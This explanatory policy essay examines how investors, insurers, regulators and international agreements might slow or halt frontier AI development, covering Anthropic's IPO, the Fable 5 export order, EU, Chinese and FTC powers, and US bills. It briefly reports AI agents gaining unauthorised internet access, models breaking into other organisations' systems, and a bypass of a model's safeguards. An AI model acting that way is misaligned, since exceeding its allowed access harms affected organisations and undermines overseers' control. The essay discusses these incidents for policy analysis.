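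On 11 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. He also argued that OpenAI must be free to make decisions that don't obviously benefit its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

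Safety was probably not the only reason OpenAI delayed its share offering. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was already leaning towards 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its offering and then tumbled. Since market conditions also favoured waiting, the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety.

Two weeks after the interview, OpenAI paused some of its training for six days and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Being private may have made these decisions easier, but Anthropic announced a longer delay to a training run soon after it went public. Staying private also let OpenAI put off publishing a prospectus, in which a company must tell investors about its finances and risks.

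### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. On 10 November it announced that it would offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). That range valued the company well below the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Eight days later Anthropic increased the offer to 980 million shares and the price to $83. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in any public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

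More than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus warn investors about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills quotes the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. But a company can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, so a long list of warnings protects Anthropic without obliging it to change anything.

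Investors also have little financial reason to pay less for shares because AI might cause human extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. An investor who keeps cash instead of buying Anthropic's shares loses everything in that case too, so the choice only matters financially in the other 90% of cases. The risk of a smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic but spared everyone else would lower the share price much more.

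Anthropic's prospectus gives little reason to expect a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does. The six-week delay to pretraining, which Anthropic chose on its own, fits poorly with this conclusion unless the delay is too short to count as pacing. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit revenue, so investors who follow it will treat caution as a risk to the share price.

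### Loans and fixed payments

Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. Mills adds that missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others, which could force it to repay debts early and make it lose access to computers. This makes a long slowdown more dangerous for the company than the lost sales alone. For example, a company that has sales of 100, owes 60 for computing and spends 30 on everything else makes a profit of 10. If a slowdown cuts its sales by 15% and its costs stay the same, it loses 5.

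Anthropic has large financial reserves, however. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion before the offering, almost eight times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The offering raised about $79 billion more for the company itself, before fees. Anthropic could use this money to survive a pause or to buy more computing power, and its business plan suggests it will buy computing power.

Lenders could also tie a loan's interest rate to safety. Some companies already have loans whose rate rises if they miss an environmental target, and an AI developer's loan could charge more if it failed an outside audit. The usual adjustments are small, though. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs $25 million a year, which is about three hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. To stop a dangerous training run, a lender would need the right to demand its money back. It might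 hesitate to use that right, because it could lose more than anyone if the borrower went bankrupt.

### Who can overrule the investors

Buying Anthropic's shares gives an investor very little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so the other shareholders cannot pass a resolution on those matters without its support. Strategic business partners hold mainly non-voting shares.

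Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people its work affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people at risk, can sue to enforce that balance.

The Trust has used its power to choose directors, including Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or made the company stop any work. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. The Trust therefore offers decent protection against shareholders who want less safety, but it is doubtful whether it would protect against founders who are wrong about safety.

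OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company but could appoint and remove all the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, and an agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so if the Foundation overruled the company's board, it would often be overruling its own directors.

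There is no public record of the committee stopping a release. The non-profit's board did fire Altman in 2023, but it had to take him back when staff threatened to leave. It had complained about his candour, not about a particular dangerous model. A board with a clear test result and support from its staff might do better, but nobody has tried this.

### Shareholder votes on AI

Investors in the larger technology companies have asked for more information about AI risks through shareholder resolutions. None of the four below passed.

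| Company and date | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the data used to train AI | 36% |

The totals understate how much support the resolutions had among ordinary shareholders at Meta and Alphabet, where founders control most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, so if he voted against, the 17% in favor was more than two-fifths of the remaining votes. At Alphabet, where two founders control about 51%, the same calculation gives more than a third. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its 21% in 2023 represents weaker support among ordinary shareholders than Meta's 17%.

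American resolutions of this kind are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote. All four asked for a report, and none asked a company to slow its research. A report could still help if it revealed something a regulator or a rival needed to know. But these votes are very weak evidence about whether shareholders would accept lower profits to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

### Selling shares or staying to argue

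When an investor sells shares on the stock market, another investor buys them and the company's bank balance doesn't change. Selling can affect the company only indirectly, through the share price. If enough investors refuse to own the shares, the price falls and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Its cost of capital is then higher, and some projects may no longer be worth funding.

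Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They modelled a market in which some investors refuse to hold certain companies. The other investors must then hold more of those companies than they would like, and they demand a higher return for doing so. The increase depends on how much money the refusing investors have, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. With realistic figures, the cost of capital rose by less than half a basis point, or 0.005 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen then looked at companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible firms and found no detectable effect on their cost of capital.

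A simplified version of the model shows why the number is so small. If the avoided shares are about as risky as the market, then:

rise in cost of capital ≈ P × x × (1 − ρ²) × f / (1 − f)

Here P is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, x is the avoided companies' part of the market, ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares, and f is the fraction of all money held by investors who refuse to own them. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the market, P is 6% and ρ is 0.9. If investors with a fifth of all money refused to own them, the companies' cost of capital would rise by about 0.09 percentage points. A company that expects to earn 15% on a data centre would still build it. To raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, investors with about three-quarters of all money would have to refuse.

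The estimate is less reliable for a private company that depends on a few large backers, because if one refuses to invest, nobody else could end up replacing the money. It also assumes that the remaining investors will buy at a slightly lower price, which they may not do in a panic. Neither exception applied in November, when Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a higher price.

Raising a company's financing costs could backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing became more expensive. An AI company short of money might similarly release a model early or cut safety staff, who bring in no revenue.

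Investors who keep their shares can press companies for changes, which researchers call engagement. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 requests on environmental, social and governance matters that a large asset manager made to 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% of the requests succeeded. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why voting can work better than selling shares. Each shareholder bears only a tiny part of a safeguard's cost, so a majority who care even slightly about the harm to others may vote for it.

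This evidence favours engagement, but the advantage is smaller in AI. Founders with a majority of votes can block the mechanism that Broccardo and colleagues describe. The successful requests in *Active Ownership* took about a year and a half on average, long enough for the length of task that AI can complete to grow about 32-fold at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Engagement is therefore better suited to winning lasting access for evaluators than to stopping a particular training run.

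### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers can make safeguards profitable for AI companies by charging lower premiums to companies that adopt them. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $3 million a year and cuts its expected annual claims from $10 million to $5 million. If the insurer lowers the annual premium by $5 million, the company saves $2 million a year by installing the safeguard. But the insurer has to be able to tell that the safeguard works, and frontier AI is too new for insurers to judge this from past claims, as they usually would.

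Many insurers have preferred to exclude AI from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers mostly fear that a single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

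An insurance exclusion first affects the businesses that use AI. They may buy less of it, or demand that the developer pay for any damage, and either would give the developer a reason to be careful. But a developer with enough money can carry on uninsured. Frontier AI developers face no insurance requirement comparable to the one for American nuclear operators.

Insurance also covers too little of the damage from the worst outcomes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although some people disputed the figure. If an accident caused $1 trillion of damage, the insurers would pay at most 0.03% of it, so the premium would hardly reflect the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's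 S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A government could require more cover, but it would probably have to pay for the largest losses itself.

### The sell-off of late 2026

Reduced funding can slow AI development even when nobody intends to make AI safer. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

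Several kinds of evidence could show whether a fall in funding reflects doubts about returns or a course correction.

| Evidence | Doubts about returns | Response to danger |
|---|---|---|
| When prices fall | After bad news about profits, debt or construction | After an incident or an alarming test |
| Which companies fall most | Those with the most debt and the least revenue | Those with the worst safety records |
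| What investors ask for | Lower spending | Outside checks and better safeguards |
| What companies cut | Whatever loses money, perhaps including safety work | The most dangerous training and tests |
| What happens when money returns | Work resumes as before | The new safeguards or limits stay |

The autumn's market falls look much more like a response to doubts about returns than to safety warnings. The index did not have its worst day after the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's resignation. The PHLX semiconductor index lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, although chip makers have had no incidents with rogue agents of their own. Two weeks after the fall of 5 November, investors bought a record amount of shares in a company that had disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

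The two causes can overlap, though. An agreement to slow AI development would reduce orders for chips, so an investor who expected one might sell chip shares for a safety-related reason without saying so. Share prices on the day of a safety announcement are better evidence, if analysts adjust for movements in the wider market. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced its training delay suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much. Their reaction to a delay long enough to let a rival overtake the company would be more informative.

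## What a government can order

A government can order a developer to withdraw a particular model, whereas falling share prices put pressure on every AI company, whether or not its models are dangerous. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone that night. The department used its powers over exports because Congress has never passed a law for stopping dangerous AI models.

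### Who can stop what today

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a release | Commerce Department, through export controls | European Commission | Nobody, on AI safety grounds | Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Recall a model | Commerce Department, through export controls | European Commission | Nobody, on AI safety grounds | Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
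| Require a licence | Commerce Department, for exports only | Nobody, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | Nobody | Cyberspace Administration, through registration |
| Suspend specified work in a data centre | Nobody has a specific power | Nobody has a specific power | Nobody has a specific power | National and local governments, in an emergency |
| Use emergency powers | President | Mostly national governments | Ministers | National and local governments |
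| Enforce consumer law | Federal Trade Commission and the states | National authorities | Competition and Markets Authority | State Administration for Market Regulation |

These authorities need very different evidence, and some can act much faster than others.

| Authority | What it has to show | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy reason, which it can keep secret | Same day |
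| US president | A declared emergency, usually involving a foreign threat or war | Same day, with court challenges afterwards |
| Federal Trade Commission | That a company probably deceived consumers or harmed them unfairly | Often years; weeks if a court grants an interim order |
| European Commission | That restricting the model is necessary and appropriate | No deadline; probably months |
| UK ministers | An emergency that existing law cannot deal with in time | Same day, but the rules lapse after seven days unless parliament approves them |
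| UK Competition and Markets Authority | A breach of consumer law | Usually months |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A failed assessment, or a serious or uncorrected breach of its rules | Before launch, or soon after finding the breach |
| Chinese governments, in an emergency | That an emergency has happened or is about to | Same day |

American emergency laws are poorly suited to AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with threats from abroad, so a president could use it more easily against a Chinese model than an American one. A communications law lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" during a war or the threat of one, but no court has decided whether those include data centres. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to do anything.

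Privacy regulators have sometimes acted faster than any body responsible for AI safety. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, after a leak and doubts about the company's legal right to train on personal information. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority had to show a breach of data law, and a dangerous model may not involve one.

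Most of these powers apply to products that reach customers, so they do not cover much of what happens inside a company. No authority in the United States, the EU or Britain has a specific power to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

### The order against Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, the Miami Herald reported. But the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order either. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding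 to problems with the release (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including in the United States. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off Americans too. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company as forced to disable all access. Export directives normally block future sales, and the Miami Herald observed that applying one to a model already in service made the order look more like a product recall.

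On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the episode began, it removed the remaining restrictions following a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The American government can therefore act quickly enough. But the order had no published trigger or condition for lifting it, so other developers could not learn what to avoid, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the recall. The order also left Anthropic free to train a more capable successor.

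### What the EU can demand

The EU has the most explicit recall power of the four. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The code of practice sets more detailed requirements, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Before putting a model on the market, developers have to write a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The framework must sort models into risk tiers by measurable capability, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model might reach it. That estimate could give regulators the early warning they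 usually lack, although it comes from the developer. A company can refuse to sign the code, but then has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. It can then ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act this is a request, but a company that ignores it risks the maximum fine. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

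As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not ordered a recall. Its procedure is better suited to dealing with a model that has been on sale for months than to stopping an attack already under way, and the Act may not apply at all to a model that never reaches the European market.

### China's four-phase framework

Under rules from August 2023, China requires companies to register generative AI that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI must, among other things, uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and be reliable. Officials can use the assessment to stop a launch, but it was designed mainly to control content, and the rules exempt research systems that are not offered to the public.

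A separate body of law deals with emergencies. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later that year a national standards committee published guidelines for AI that follow the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law. They define four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model. If agents at a Chinese company behaved as OpenAI's did in July, the phases could apply as follows:

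1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Before the test, the company would have set a capability threshold, written a plan and decided who could stop the work.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** An alert about unauthorised internet access would lead to a severity rating and a report to the authorities.
3. **Response and rescue.** The company would cut the agents off. If officials declared an emergency, they could suspend business activities that might make the harm worse, which could include work in a data centre.
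4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** The company would repair the damage, review its own response and change its plan before resuming.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make frontier safety policies compulsory, because their thresholds and planned safeguards fit the first two phases well. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, already have a voluntary framework in which crossing a "yellow line" calls for more oversight and crossing a "red line" can halt development or release. China's emergency system is better suited than the EU's to stopping work within hours. But Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as an emergency, and outsiders would find it hard to check their reasons.

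### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, began investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken that law. It confirmed in October that it had issued subpoenas, and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* adds that people at other AI companies received similar demands, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs models.

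The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions, so a developer that advertised safeguards it did not use could be liable. This gives some legal force to promises in frontier safety policies, even where no AI law applies. To prove unfairness, the agency has to show that a product causes substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the product's benefits do not outweigh it.

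The FTC can use consumer law to make a company delete an AI model or stop using it. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Both companies settled, but a frontier developer with billions at stake might fight for years. The FTC can ask a court for a temporary order during the case, but it would need evidence of a probable violation, and a frightening result from an internal test might not show one. An FTC inquiry is more likely to make companies keep their promises than to slow them down.

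### Three American proposals

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. An agency or authorised private testers would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

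Politico published a draft bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and it was much weaker. Then on 30 November Amodei set out five principles that went further than his June proposal, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
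- Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block releases, internal use and training.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. One version would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

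Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

| | Amodei's principles | Anthropic's draft bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk to the public | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait |
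| What the government could stop | Release, internal use and training | Release or use | Development |
| Decision-maker | The government, through a defined administrative process | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Congress, by setting the ban in law |
| Burden of proof | Not settled | On the Commerce Department | To show that a system fits the definition, not that it would cause harm |

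#### The dispute over the draft bill

The draft takes its damage threshold from California law, so it would also have missed the Hugging Face incident. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to be "imminent", which is an obstacle because early warnings are most useful well before the harm is close.

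Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects most strongly to how the court would decide whether to block a model. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would need no licence, so Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The bill would also stop states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found some improvements over the bill's main rival in Congress, including provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

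Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody can meet it, and promised to revise the limits on state law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent.

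How much certainty to require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from leaving a dangerous one available, and C the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

If failing to block a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the government should block a model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If it would do only four times as much harm, the threshold is 20%. A court that required danger to be more likely than not would use a 50% threshold in both cases. Mowshowitz in effect argues that the harm from a dangerous model would be enormous. Anthropic replies that an official who can block models too easily may use the power for other purposes, which adds to the harm of blocking. But that harm is small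 if the first order lasts only a few days, so a short emergency order followed by a full hearing seems better than requiring Commerce to win in court first.

The superintelligence ban avoids this argument about probabilities but raises one about definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. A narrow definition, though, might let a developer build everything except the final system. Casar said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, which brings his position closer to Amodei's fourth principle.

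### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration argues that American companies must stay ahead of China and that regulation would hold them back. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration also objects to making companies follow different rules in every state. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, although Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

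The concern about China is a serious objection to a long slowdown by one country, because that country would lose its lead, as a company does when it pauses alone. It is a weaker objection to stopping one dangerous model for a few weeks. Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking chip exports to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and guarding models from theft. These measures could lengthen the lead, but nobody can be sure by how much.

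The administration has not consistently opposed government control, since its Commerce Department forced the recall of Fable 5. It has been more willing to use its own discretion than to accept fixed rules. Companies might reasonably prefer even a strict law to this discretion if the law had a known standard and a right of appeal.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but a president can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.

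### Pausing specified research in a data centre

An order against releasing a model does not stop a company from using that model to build the next one. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, address this problem in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less.

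Whether AI progress speeds up once AI does all the research depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but discoveries get harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A 60-day government review would then span as much progress as 600 days do now. These estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress.

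Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their powers in advance. They suggest that policymakers consider:

- requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their methods improve;
- making continued development depend on adequate monitoring, or limiting how far capabilities can rise in a given period;
- keeping some automated research on networks with no outside connection;
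- supervising the data centres that run automated research and agreeing with their operators on how to pause specific workloads.

Pausing a workload is much more precise than closing a data centre. Suppose a data centre devotes 70% of its chips to serving customers, 20% to AI agents doing research and 10% to other work. Closing it would cut off every customer, possibly including hospitals, while a targeted order would stop only the research. But the operator has to be able to tell research from customer use. It can measure electricity and network traffic, but these may not reveal what a computation is for. A company could also disguise research as customer use or move it to another site. So the government would need records from the company, inspectors who could check them, and an order that covered all the company's sites.

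The same precision is politically dangerous, because a badly designed power could, Chan and colleagues warn, let a government "slow R&D at all but a favored company". The Fable 5 order shows how this might happen. Anthropic said other companies' models could find the same software flaw, yet the order applied only to Anthropic, and its rivals had 18 days without competition from its best models. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours.

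A secret order makes it hard to answer the suspicion that officials meant to help a competitor, though none of this proves that they did. Amodei's June proposal would confine the blocking power to the four named dangers and add protections against political favouritism. A law could also require officials to test rival models for the same fault within days, tell a court their reasons, and let the order expire unless the court renewed it. A favoured company could still benefit, but only for a few days.

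### Thalidomide and the bill already in Congress

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before.

Under a 1938 US law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for Merrell's drug thalidomide, found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell repeatedly pressed her and her superiors. In early 1961 she read a report linking thalidomide to nerve damage and asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She did not know that it caused birth defects,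 but she could keep it off the market without proving harm because Merrell's evidence was incomplete.

In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth. The United States largely escaped, but Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely regulated. The FDA later identified 17 affected children in the country, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Blocking the sale had not stopped Merrell from distributing the drug before approval, and a ban on releasing an AI model would likewise not stop its developer from using it.

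Congress already had a drug bill, though Senator Estes Kefauver had written it mainly to lower prices. He introduced it in April 1961 after more than a year of hearings on the industry. It would have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962 opponents in a Senate committee had stripped out much of it. On 15 July *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on its front page. The Senate unanimously passed a stronger version in August, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

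The final law kept Kefauver's requirement that companies prove a drug works, but dropped the compulsory licences that would have reduced prices. Legislators added controls prompted by thalidomide, including a general rule that patients must consent to taking experimental drugs. The law also ended automatic approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had run out of time. And it let the health secretary suspend a drug immediately if it posed an imminent hazard.

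Kefauver's draft helped Congress act quickly, but it also shaped the law Congress passed. Thalidomide was an effective but unsafe sedative, yet one of the law's most important new requirements was proof that drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers attributed part of the fall to different causes.

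The closest AI equivalent to Kefauver's bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with five cosponsors on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Its sponsors had circulated a draft in June, before the attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's requirements, with stricter duties for larger developers. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing models in August. His proposal resembles the controls on experimental drugs that Congress added in 1962, because both respond to harm that began before a product was on sale. After a worse incident, Congress would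 probably start from this bill or one of its competitors, and might have only weeks to reconsider who must prove what before a model can be stopped.

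## Agreements between countries and how they are checked

Congress can bind American developers but has no authority over a developer in Beijing. To change AI's course together, governments need a shared understanding of the danger, a limit they can measure, a way to detect breaches, and a reason for other countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, met all four conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no way to detect breaches, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for most of two decades. In 2026 governments began to agree that AI is dangerous, but they have not yet set an international limit on it.

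### How countries saved the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. For the same reason, almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which reacts with ozone (O₃) and then with a loose oxygen atom:

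Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also survive for decades, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them. But Molina and Rowland were relying on chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the theory. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Many American consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays without waiting for that evidence, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These bans cost little because pumps and other gases already worked in spray cans, often more cheaply. CFCs were harder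 to replace in refrigerators. World CFC production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew. DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely.

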